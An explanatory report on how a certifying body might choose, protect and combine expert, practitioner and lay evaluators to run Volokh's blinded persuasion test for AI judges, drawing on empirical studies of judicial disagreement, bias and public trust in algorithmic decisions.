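# Choosing and Protecting the Evaluators Who Certify an AI Judge

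## The proposed test and what it asks of its evaluators

An AI judge is an AI system that decides a legal dispute and writes the opinion, the document that states the decision and the reasons for it. An AI arbitrator does the same work when the parties have agreed by contract to have their disputes decided outside court. Scholars were asking by the 1970s whether computers could or should replace judges, but the question stayed hypothetical for decades because no program could write a legal argument worth reading. Some programs now can. A legal system that wanted to use one as a judge would need a way to find out whether it is good enough.

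In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, proposed a test for AI judges. Expert evaluators would grade the AI's opinions beside opinions by human judges, and the AI would pass if its opinions persuaded them at least as often as those of the average human judge it would replace. The evaluators would be blinded, meaning that they wouldn't know which opinions were the AI's or see anything else that could sway them improperly. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test; a plainer name is "persuasion test".

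This report also uses three terms that go beyond the article. Certification is a finding that a named version of an AI judge passed the test for a stated class of cases. The certifying body is the institution that appoints the evaluators, runs the test and issues the certificate. The vendor is whoever builds or sells the AI judge, including a non-profit or a court that builds its own. No court or regulator appears to have run the whole procedure.

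### How the test works

The test's name comes from the American folk song about John Henry, a railroad worker who drove steel into rock by hand, raced a steam drill, won, and died of the effort. Volokh points out that the railroad had little reason to care who won, because it could not hire a crew of John Henrys. A drill that beat the average crew was worth buying. The machine in the modified contest therefore competes against ordinary performers.

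The organisers recruit about ten average performers in some skilled occupation and enter the AI as one more contestant. Every contestant does the same ten or so tasks. Where nobody can measure success objectively, a panel of about ten experts grades all the work blind, and the AI passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. Volokh would not require the panel to be unanimous, and a majority or supermajority might be enough, depending on how cautious the organisers want to be. He uses ten as a round number for illustration and offers no statistical argument for it.

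For judges, the tasks are cases and the products are opinions. Ten judges and one AI, each deciding ten cases, produce 110 opinions, and an evaluator who spent an hour on each would need nearly three weeks of full-time reading. It takes less work to use cases that human judges have already decided. The AI decides each case on the same papers, and the evaluators compare its opinion with the existing human one, called the comparator opinion.

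Volokh also sketches how an AI might choose which side wins. The system would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each result open to the judge, estimate how persuasive each opinion is, and issue the one it rated highest. In a landlord's suit to evict a tenant, it would write one opinion for the landlord and one for the tenant, then issue the one it rated more persuasive.

P, as Volokh notes, is always persuasiveness to a particular group of readers, so a vendor who knows roughly who will sit on the panel has good reason to estimate P from similar readers. The choice of evaluators therefore shapes the AI judge itself. If the evaluators like close reading of statutory text and distrust arguments from a statute's purpose, the system that passes will probably write that way, and it will go on doing so in every case it later decides.

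### Why persuasion and not correctness

Volokh would have evaluators judge whether an opinion persuades them, rather than count how often the AI gets the law right, because no one has an authoritative set of answers. Lawyers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and a single lawyer will often say that several answers to the same question are defensible, especially when the law uses terms such as "reasonable". Any evaluator can still say whether an opinion persuaded them that its result was legally correct, whatever they understand by "correct", and whether they agreed with its discretionary decisions, such as the length of a sentence. Ordinary litigation already works this way, since the side that persuades the judge wins. An organiser who cares about another quality, such as compassion, can add it to the question that the evaluators answer.

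Here, an opinion "persuades" an evaluator if the evaluator agrees with it after reading it, even if they already held that view. Someone who would have found for the tenant anyway counts as persuaded by an opinion that finds for the tenant. An opinion that reaches the result an evaluator already favours therefore has an advantage, however well it is argued, and the test partly measures evaluators' existing views.

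Volokh distinguishes being persuaded by an opinion from calling it persuasive. Lawyers often call a brief persuasive when they mean that it is well made, even though they still disagree with it. His argument for the test requires actual agreement, because an evaluator can admire an opinion's craft without believing that its author reached the right legal answer. An evaluator who is persuaded does believe this, and Volokh argues that it makes little sense to say that an author who keeps reaching the right answer is bad at judging.

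The score sheet has to preserve the distinction between admiring an opinion and believing its result is correct. Evaluators can answer "Which opinion is better argued?" by picking the one they admire more. "Having read both, which result do you believe is correct?" is closer to what Volokh had in mind. When the two opinions reach opposite results, this question forces a choice, since an evaluator can admire both opinions but can hardly believe both results. When they reach the same result, an evaluator may accept the two equally, and any preference between them will reflect the writing more than the judging.

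A panel of experts can be persuaded and still be wrong, because its members may share a mistake or a skilled writer may mislead even careful readers. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders, and that without an objective measure "the best we can do is select evaluators whom we trust".

Volokh does not extend the persuasion criterion to findings of fact. There is a correct answer to whether a witness lied, and a convincing opinion can still get it wrong. To test fact-finding, he would give the AI and several experienced judges documents and recordings of testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence surfaced later, and count who got it right. A certificate that rests on persuasion alone should therefore cover only disputes in which the facts are agreed or someone else has found them.

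### The average judge as the baseline

Under what Volokh calls the Ordinary Schlub Criterion, the AI has to match the average person it would replace, not the best. He compares it to self-driving cars, which are useful once they drive as well as ordinary drivers. Without the AI, a litigant would get whichever judge is on duty, so that judge is the fair comparison.

The test compares a candidate with the average judge in the relevant pool. A candidate for a state trial court competes with state trial judges, while a candidate for the US Supreme Court competes with the experienced appellate judges whom a president might otherwise nominate. This is why the definition of certification refers to a "stated class of cases". A pass in consumer debt cases before a busy local court is no evidence about complex commercial appeals, where the cases are harder and the human judges are stronger. The baseline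 also depends on honest sampling. Taking comparator opinions only from a court's most admired judge would set the bar too high, and taking them only from a judge who is often reversed would set it too low.

Two judges with the same average error rate may do very different amounts of harm if one makes small misjudgments and the other occasionally makes an absurd decision that ruins somebody. In discussing courtroom interpreters, Volokh says that the machine's mistakes should be no more frequent and no more serious than a human's, because turning "I didn't do it" into "I did it" is worse than a clumsy phrase. The same surely holds for judges, but with ten test cases, evaluators are unlikely to see an error that occurs once in five hundred.

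### From assistant to decision-maker

Volokh proposes introducing AI judges in stages. He starts with AI interpreters, then moves to AI that writes briefs for lawyers, and then to AI that works as a court's staff attorney, a lawyer employed to draft opinions for the judge. At first the AI staff attorney writes opinions for results the judge dictates. Later it also proposes the results. If human judges find that they almost never need to revise its drafts, and it also passes the persuasion test, Volokh would promote it to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner. He thinks this would generally need a constitutional amendment in the United States. AI arbitration could come earlier, since the parties can consent to it, and he imagines business and consumer groups agreeing on test cases for an AI arbitrator.

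He describes the promotion as a switch from "retail" to "wholesale" evaluation. Before promotion, a partner reads and corrects each of the associate's briefs. Promotion replaces that review with one overall verdict on the associate's judgment. Certification would do the same for an AI judge.

The law has long tolerated help with drafting, as long as the person helping doesn't make the decision. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitration award as a trainee lawyer in South Africa in 1999. The losing company found out from the fee account and challenged the award, arguing that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to a clerk. The Supreme Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrator because the parties had agreed that the assistant could do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The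 ruling doesn't support wholesale certification of an AI judge, because that would remove the human direction.

By late 2026, AI was drafting documents for courts and arbitrators, and humans were signing them. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. In Reason's *Signs of AI Authorship in Federal Appellate Opinions* (2026), the lawyer Josh Morrow reports running about 2,250 of that year's published US appeals court opinions through an AI-text detector. More than 50 showed signs of AI writing, most of them only in small part, compared with none of about 300 from January 2022. Morrow considers this strong but not conclusive evidence. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reported that California judges were testing an AI assistant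 and that litigants would not know whether it was reviewing their case. Official rules varied, but they kept the decision with a person. Quebec's courts told judges not to use AI for legal reasoning, deciding the outcome or drafting reasons, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). The US National Center for State Courts was more permissive about drafting, which it rated a moderate risk, but it ruled out automated decisions about incarceration, family relations and health, according to its risk table, reproduced in R Street's *Due Processing*.

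### How much rests on the panel

Under retail evaluation, a careless reader does limited damage because another judge reads the next draft. A ten-person certification panel gives its verdict only once. If the AI judge then decides 20,000 cases a year, that one verdict takes the place of human review in all of them.

The evaluators would also have less to go on than the people who appoint human judges. A human candidate has a career, a reputation and a sworn oath, none of which an AI judge has. Volokh acknowledges that only its written justifications could persuade anyone to accept its decisions. He also relies on the evaluators' experience to catch manipulative argument. In cases that develop the law, the evaluators must assess predictions about how a new rule would work in practice, and he concedes that an AI might win in such cases only because its predictions matched the evaluators' own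 mistakes.

Volokh's test relies heavily on its evaluators, but he says little about how to find suitable people or keep them honest. He usually suggests a panel of retired judges. He discusses pay in only one sentence, about AI that writes briefs, where he says the developer would probably pay a credible, impartial organisation to run the test, perhaps a panel of retired judges paid a flat fee up front. For an AI on a supreme court, where ideology matters more, he considers making elected politicians the evaluators or letting voters elect legal experts to do it, and he raises the possibility of staggered eighteen-year terms. He sketches these arrangements without specifying who should appoint a county court's panel, on what grounds anyone could remove an evaluator, or whether an evaluator may take a consulting job with the vendor the following year.

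Paying a flat fee in advance helps protect the evaluators' independence, because they earn the same whether the AI passes or fails, but it doesn't remove the pressure to secure future work. If vendors can choose among testing organisations, an organisation whose panels fail too many products will lose business, and its evaluators will know that. Evaluators can therefore be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of those who pay, appoint or employ them, without a bribe or even a conversation. Volokh worries at some length about hackers and hidden software glitches, but someone could bias the result without touching the software by influencing the ten people who read the AI's opinions.

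### Two ways to be wrong

A panel can certify an AI judge that is worse than the average judge of the court concerned, or reject one that is at least as good.

Small tests produce both errors by chance alone. Suppose the panel chooses between the AI's opinion and the comparator in each of ten cases, and the AI passes with five wins. An AI that would win four comparisons in ten on average still passes about 37% of the time, and one that would win six in ten fails about 17% of the time. Requiring more wins would make the weaker system less likely to pass, but it would also reject the stronger one more often. Nobody can choose sensibly between those risks without knowing who each error would harm.

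A wrongful certification harms litigants. A bad human judge harms the people in one courtroom, but a single program might hear most of a jurisdiction's cases and make the same mistake in all of them until somebody notices. Litigants also have few remedies. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) describes a federal case in Nevada, *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a man sued a state judge for allegedly letting AI make an entire ruling. The court held that judicial immunity protected the judge even if the allegation was true. The man could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. With an AI judge there would be no one to discipline, which leaves the appeal, and Volokh wonders whether appeals would be of much use if a similar program heard them. *Phillips* did not address whether a litigant could sue the vendor.

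A wrongful rejection harms people who are harder to find. Volokh expects AI judges to be cheaper and faster than human ones and free of some human prejudices, with the largest gains for poor and middle-class litigants. If he is right, rejecting a good AI judge means that those litigants go on waiting, paying for lawyers, or giving up claims they would have won, and they won't learn that a panel's decision was the reason. The vendor will know at once that it has lost the sale, and will probably complain to the evaluator about strictness. Future litigants probably won't complain about leniency.

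### The decisions a certifying body must take

Anyone running the test would have to make the following choices in roughly this order, because most of the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. What is up for certification: which version of the AI judge, for which court and class of cases, and whether those cases include disputed facts, which call for a test of accuracy.
2. Who the evaluators will be, how many of them the panel needs, and whether people without legal training should sit beside the experts.
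3. Which cases the AI will decide, who picks them, and which human opinions will represent the average judge.
4. What the evaluators will see of each case, and how to hide the authorship of the opinions.
5. What question they will answer, how to combine their answers, and what result counts as a pass. The body should fix all of this before anyone reads an opinion.
6. Whether to appoint adversarial reviewers, people whose assignment is to find what is wrong with an opinion or to make the AI judge fail.
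7. Who pays for the test, and what contact the vendor and the court may have with the evaluators before, during and after it.
8. Whether the institution that appoints the evaluators should also issue the certificate, and who can overrule it.
9. How long the certificate lasts, and which changes to the model, the law or the caseload end it early. Volokh suggested rerunning the test every three years, about as often as people replaced their computers.

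## Judges, practising lawyers and academics as evaluators

Volokh would usually fill the panel with retired judges, but a certifying body could also recruit sitting judges, law professors or litigators. All of them read opinions for a living, but for different purposes, and an AI judge would change their work in different ways. Researchers have studied how most of these groups decide cases or grade legal writing. Hardly any of the studies had people grade judicial opinions, so the findings only partly apply to a certification test.

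### Serving judges

A serving judge has the most current knowledge of the job the AI would do. A housing court judge knows how tenants without lawyers tend to garble a good defence, and which loosely worded orders bring the parties back a month later. Judges also notice how an opinion will affect later cases. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, a published conversation (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, says that when the law compels a result that will make a bad precedent, she will probably rule aloud from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote explaining that a higher court's authority binds her. A judge with that habit would object to an AI that wrote a sweeping opinion where a short order would do, though a reader who has never had to deal with the effects of a precedent might admire it.

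Serving judges are more likely to miss the errors that their colleagues also make. If every judge in a court uses the same shortcut when calculating damages, an evaluator from that court will probably not notice it in the AI's opinion. Judges also rely on lawyers to show them what is wrong with an argument. Norton says that she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. In a certification test, nobody argues against the AI's opinion unless the certifying body appoints someone to do it.

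Many serving judges have already used AI in their work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding federal judges had used at least one AI tool in judicial work, and 30% had used AI for legal research. A judge who has caught such a tool inventing a case will check citations more carefully, while one who has used it for a year without trouble may check them less.

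A serving judge's interests could bias them for or against an AI judge. If the AI took over their whole docket, they could lose their post, or the state could more easily leave the next vacancy unfilled. If it took only the uncontested debt claims, it would spare them tedious work, and a judge with several hundred pending files may read its opinions generously. The certifying body should therefore ask which cases the certificate would cover and who hears them now. Judges from a different court at the same level have less at stake, but they know less of the local law.

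Certification could also create a conflict of interest. Suppose an appellate judge sits on the panel, the AI passes, and a tenant then appeals one of its rulings to that judge's court. The judge has already told the certifying body that the AI's opinions are persuasive. The judge could step aside, but a small appellate court that lent half its members to the panel would soon run short of judges to hear appeals.

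### Retired judges

Retirement removes most of these difficulties. A retired judge has no docket to lose, no court administrator to please and no appeals to hear, and can more easily spare the weeks of reading. The main weakness is that a retired judge's knowledge of the law may be out of date. For example, someone who left the bench before the legislature rewrote the eviction statute may mark down an AI opinion that applies the new rule correctly or, worse, accept one that applies the old rule. The certifying body could brief retired judges on the current law, or recruit only those who have sat within the last few years.

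Retired judges may still have money at stake. Many in the United States work as private arbitrators and mediators, and an AI arbitrator that passed the test would compete with them for the simpler disputes. Others have joined organizations that build such systems. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, led the American Arbitration Association when it launched its AI Arbitrator. A disclosure form that covered only shares in the vendor would miss an evaluator's arbitration fees, which could matter more.

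Long experience with advocates may well make retired judges harder to mislead, as Volokh expects, but it doesn't seem to make judges agree more with one another.

### How far judges disagree about the same file

In early 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont took part in an experiment on their own sentencing. Over six weeks each judge received about thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, and returned the sentence they would have imposed. Twenty of the reports came from real cases chosen to reflect the courts' ordinary business, with the names and dates changed. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, ranked the answers to each case from the most to the least severe. Four of the twenty cases give an idea of the spread (fines left out):

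| Offence | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and racketeering | 20 years in prison | 10 years in prison | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

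The disagreement extended beyond a few outlying judges. In the extortion case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant, and in 12 of those they still disagreed after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences.

The judges knew that no real person would serve these sentences, so they may have taken less care than usual. To test this, Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at how judges with more than five years on the federal bench sentenced eight kinds of offence they saw regularly. The spread in sentences hardly changed, which is also the study's best evidence that experience doesn't produce agreement.

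A more recent study dealt with the problem of low stakes by using a real examination. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* analysed the answers of 232 candidates for judicial office in Poland, who had six and a half hours to sentence the same defendant from the same court file of over 100 pages and explain their decision at length. The candidates were beginners, but they had every reason to be careful because their careers depended on the result. Some gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term.

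There is some evidence that judges sometimes disagree about questions of law, though they might agree more on these than on sentencing, where they have unusually wide discretion. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner discussed an experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

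The verdict on a close case will therefore depend heavily on which judges are on the certifying body's panel. Suppose that 60% of a state's judges would send a certain defendant to prison. A panel of ten of them, chosen at random, would have a majority for prison only about 63% of the time. It would split evenly about 20% of the time, and have a majority against prison about 17% of the time. Using more cases or more evaluators reduces some of the effect of chance.

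A certifying body would gain little by pairing a judge reputed to be harsh with one reputed to be lenient. Partridge and Eldridge found that very few judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient. Almost all were relatively tough in some cases and relatively mild in others, with no pattern that the researchers could identify.

Disagreement among judges might also make the test easier to pass. Suppose each evaluator compares two sentences for the same defendant and prefers the one closer to what they would have imposed. At least half would have imposed the median sentence or a harsher one, and at least half the median or a milder one, so no other sentence can beat the median in a majority vote. An AI that always chose the median would win or tie nearly every comparison with an individual human judge, even if its reasons were shallow. Defendants might reasonably prefer that to a sentence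 of anywhere from 3 to 20 years depending on which judge they get, but the evaluators would have learned little about the AI's judgment.

### Sympathy, precedent and the choice of panel

Judges as a group may also decide differently from people who have studied law but never been judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge received one of four versions of the file. The versions differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and in whether a fairly weak precedent supported the ruling under appeal.

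The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the sympathetic and the unsympathetic defendant. Yet the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, and discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points instead.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who had received the same materials. The students followed the precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They tried and failed to make it decide more like a judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model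 Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The researchers disagree about what this shows about judges. Spamann and Klöhn equate the effect of sympathy with bias. Posner and Saran see it as a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so anyone who thinks GPT-4o judges better than the professionals must think the same of students.

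The persuasion test does not resolve this dispute, so the certifying body settles it when it picks the panel. Suppose a tenant missed a strict filing deadline because she was in hospital, and one AI enforces the deadline while another finds an exception. Evaluators who decide as the students did would tend to be persuaded by the first AI, and evaluators who decide as those federal judges did by the second, so two panels could apply the same test honestly and certify different AIs.

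Vendors could adapt their models to whichever panel they expected. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o and two newer models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice, whereas the humans balanced the two. A vendor could therefore move a model from one extreme to the other with a sentence of instructions, but matching the human balance would take more work. By late 2026 the developers had replaced all three models, so a certifying body would have to test the current candidate for itself.

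The judges in the 2016 experiment leaned towards the sympathetic defendant but gave other reasons in writing. A vendor that used such judges' approval to train its AI to be persuasive might unintentionally teach it to favour sympathetic parties and write opinions that never mention sympathy. The evaluators' written comments would be unlikely to reveal this.

However, the evidence that judges respond to sympathy is thin. With 31 judges and four versions of the file, only about eight judges read each version. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann (2021) gave a war crimes appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and found no effect of precedent. Across these experiments, judges responded to the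 law less than one would expect, in contrast to both the students and the AI.

The participants in these studies were also deciding cases themselves rather than grading opinions. A judge who would have ruled for the sympathetic man might still be persuaded by a good opinion against him. Norton says she follows the law even when it compels a result she dislikes. A certifying body would most want an experiment in which judges and academics grade the same pairs of opinions reaching opposite results, but nobody appears to have run one.

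### Law professors

Law students are a poor substitute for law professors, and no one seems to have asked a large group of professors to decide the war crimes appeal. Spamann and Klöhn did ask law professors to predict how the judges would decide it, and the professors wrongly expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. This shows what professors believe about judges, not necessarily how they would judge the case themselves. Still, an evaluator who overestimates how closely real judges follow precedent may hold the human comparator opinions to a standard that the average judge doesn't meet.

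Academics are well placed to notice when an opinion misreads a line of cases, or when its rule would produce absurd results on slightly different facts. Many have spent years looking for these errors in exam papers. They are less likely to notice that an opinion has overlooked an affidavit or ordered something that no bailiff could carry out. They mostly read appellate opinions, while an AI judge might start with consumer debt cases. Posner argued in his lecture that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. Professors teach from the same opinions, so an AI's style of argument may appeal to them more than it should.

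The largest blinded test of academics as graders concerned teaching. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40, with ten each on the content of a case or statute, legal doctrine, the application of the law to invented facts, and policy. Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written, doing no research and aiming to spend no more than three minutes on each. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 and were instructed to keep their answers about as long as the professors' answers.

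The researchers tidied the formatting, hid who had written each answer and put the answers side by side in random order. The professors made 2,918 comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student, with no option to declare a tie. The AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with human ones. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, though one did so in only 56% of comparisons. The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers, including almost 40% of one colleague's.

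Longer answers tended to win, but length and other measurable features of style explained only part of the AI's lead. Two professors who saw the same pair of answers chose the same one about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on questions applying law to invented facts. Two people who each favoured the AI three times in four, but otherwise chose independently, would agree about 63% of the time. By this rough comparison, the professors shared a clear standard on policy but only a weak one on applying law to facts, which is closest to what a judge does. Salinas and colleagues, who calculated a minimum for each question separately, considered the agreement substantial throughout.

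The professors whose own answers did best were no more discerning as evaluators than the rest, so a certifying body may gain little by insisting on the most eminent professors. Another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, predicted the professors' majority choice about as reliably as the most typical professor did. A vendor facing an academic panel could use such a model to imitate the panel and rehearse against it, cheaply and as often as it liked.

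The 75% is not a forecast for judicial opinions. The answers ran to about 90 words, too short to hide the kind of error that can appear deep in a long opinion, and they dealt with no evidence or opposing arguments. The human answers took a few minutes to write, while a judge may spend days on an opinion with a law clerk's help, so the AI faced weaker competition than it would in a certification test. The professors were also choosing an explanation for a first-year student, and did not have to be convinced that one party should lose her home. The harm flags likewise measured the risk of misleading a student, and the study did not measure how often an AI would decide a case disastrously.

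Sixteen of the 60 professors the researchers invited volunteered, and those from top-ranked law schools were over-represented. The 16 also appear to be among the paper's co-authors. Co-authorship is a common way to credit such work, and the blinding protected individual choices, but the arrangement shows the kind of stake an academic can have in a test. Professors have no caseload to lose to an AI judge and usually few clients, but they have theories to defend, and some depend on AI companies for research access or consulting work. A professor who has written three articles against AI judges would have trouble grading one with an open mind, even without knowing which opinions were the AI's.

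### Practising lawyers

A lawyer who handles eviction cases every week reads an opinion with the losing client in mind, checking whether the judge answered the main argument, whether there is a ground for appeal, and whether the opinion describes the lease correctly. These checks are useful for evaluating an AI judge, and academics have less practice at them. Lawyers also know what happens after a ruling, for example whether landlords will respond by rewriting their standard leases.

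Experienced lawyers can still overlook things in a document they have read carefully. Norton and Rapoport mention a test by LawGeex, a company that sold contract-review software, in which experienced lawyers checked nondisclosure agreements with 85% accuracy and LawGeex's system reached 94%. A vendor has reason to publish a comparison that it wins, and contract review isn't judging, but the lawyers' error rate is a reason not to rely on one careful reader per opinion.

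Lawyers' political views may be less of a problem than one might expect. In *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, 253 sitting judges were as culturally divided as the general public over issues such as climate change and marijuana. When participants interpreted statutes, the public's answers followed their cultural values, but the answers of the judges and of 217 lawyers did not. Law students were only modestly less biased than the public, which is another reason not to use them as cheap substitutes for a professional panel.

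The statutory problems didn't test lawyers' loyalty to clients. A lawyer who has represented landlords for twenty years has probably come to find landlords' arguments convincing, so a panel of such lawyers would tend to pass an AI that favours landlords. Recruiting equal numbers from each side would help in housing or employment law, where lawyers tend to specialise in one side. Panel members may also have to argue before the AI judge later, and they could lose fees or gain clients if it makes litigation faster and cheaper. The profession also has a collective interest in who gets to judge, which is relevant to whether its own bodies should appoint the panel.

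Unlike the other groups, lawyers already have routine experience grading judges. In judicial performance evaluations, states such as Colorado, Utah and Arizona survey lawyers, jurors and other court users about judges and publish the results before voters decide whether to keep those judges in office. Jurors generally give higher marks than lawyers. They see whether a judge is courteous and explains things clearly, but have little basis for saying whether a ruling on evidence was right. Litigants see more of their own case than jurors do, but many are rating a judge who ruled against them.

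Lawyers' ratings of judges may also be biased. Rebecca Gill, Sylvia Lazos and Mallory Waters, in *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* (2011), analysed a survey of lawyers in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Women and judges from racial minorities scored significantly lower than men and white judges, and objective measures of performance didn't explain the gap. Bias among the lawyers seems a more likely explanation than faults that lawyers see in court but the measures miss, because those faults would have to be concentrated among women and minority judges. The survey covered only one county, though, so it is weak evidence about states with better questionnaires.

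In a certification test, evaluators who don't know who wrote an opinion can't mark it down for the author's race or sex. But bias could still enter through the choice of comparator opinions. If a certifying body used lawyers' survey scores to identify the "average" judges of a court, and took its comparator opinions from those judges, it would build the lawyers' prejudices into the baseline.

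## Lay panels, litigants and the make-up of the panel

Judges, lawyers and professors have legal training, but most people who receive a court's opinion do not. A certifying body could therefore add two other kinds of evaluator. Lay evaluators, like jurors, have no legal training and no connection to the dispute. Litigants are the parties to the dispute. They know its facts better than anyone and have the most to gain or lose from the result.

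### Why include people without legal training

One reason to include litigants and lay people on the panel is that judicial opinions are written partly for them. Volokh says judges write partly to persuade the parties and any interested public that the answer is right, or at least that the court considered the arguments carefully, and that the legal system's legitimacy depends partly on this. He adds that if the public won't accept a kind of judging, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if the public is being irrational. A panel made up only of retired judges would leave out the people whose refusal could end the project.

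Some of Volokh's arguments for juries also apply to evaluators. Jurors aren't government officials, so they owe nothing to prosecutors or court administrators. Many people also want ordinary citizens to help decide discretionary questions, such as whether someone behaved reasonably.

The main objection is that lay evaluators can't tell when an opinion misstates the law. Suppose a statute gives tenants fourteen days to pay overdue rent before the landlord can sue, but an opinion states with confidence that the period is ten days. The tenant paid on the twelfth day, so she loses. A housing lawyer would notice the error. A lay reader has no reason to question the number, and may even prefer this opinion to an accurate one that takes a page to explain how to count the days. Lay evaluators may also be too generous, as jurors tend to be in judicial performance surveys.

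The certifying body could give lay evaluators a summary of the law, much as a judge instructs a jury. That would solve the problem of the fourteen days. But if the case depends on what the statute means, whoever writes the summary will have decided which opinion is right before the evaluators start reading.

### What lay people rate when they rate fairness

Most experiments on lay views of AI judges ask whether a procedure is fair, not whether an opinion is good. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave each participant a short story about John Smith and asked them to rate the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. John was seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera in arbitration, asking for bail on a drugs charge, or awaiting sentence for manslaughter. He always lost, but the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing,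 and whether people could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. They ran the experiment on 1,710 US adults in 2020, then repeated the bail story with 5,086 more in 2021.

Replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. A hearing and a decision process that people could follow each raised it by about 0.3 points in both experiments. Neither feature helped human judges detectably more than it helped algorithms. In the second experiment, an algorithm with both features scored about as well as a human judge with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

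They also estimated why participants trusted the algorithm less. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about its thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether he had a chance to speak for 2%. These estimates rest on statistical assumptions that the researchers could not check. If the estimates are roughly right, good evidence of accuracy might raise public trust more than a sympathetic manner would.

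The participants knew whether a human or an algorithm had decided, and they read no opinion. Evaluators in a blinded test wouldn't know, so their scores wouldn't reflect the penalty people give algorithms, but real litigants might still apply it once they learned who had decided their cases. Blinded readers could also give the AI credit for sincerity. Volokh mentions a worry that an expression of sympathy for the loser may work only if the loser believes a human meant it. Approval from blinded lay evaluators would therefore probably overstate how well the public would accept the AI judge.

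A certifying body also cannot assume that a clearly written opinion would earn the extra 0.3 points. In the experiments, a process that people could follow was one with a flowchart showing how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result. As Volokh accepts, an AI judge's opinion may not describe how the program reached its decision.

More recent experiments added a human reviewer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. The third arrangement eliminated the fairness gap even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, an online experiment with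 264 participants, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that full automation made decisions seem less fair, and suggested that combining AI with a human might preserve trust. Lay people seem to care whether a human is involved but not to notice how much the human does, so a certifying body should not ask them whether a safeguard is adequate.

The answers also depend on which lay people one asks. In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. Yet *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, although people generally preferred human judges. The review doesn't resolve this difference, and four or five lay evaluators would be too few to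 do so.

Opinions can also shift quickly. Volokh notes that American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. A large survey, repeated every few years and open about who decides, would measure public acceptance far better than a panel. The results should go to the legislature, which has to decide whether to allow AI judges at all.

### Readers prefer opinions that reach the result they want

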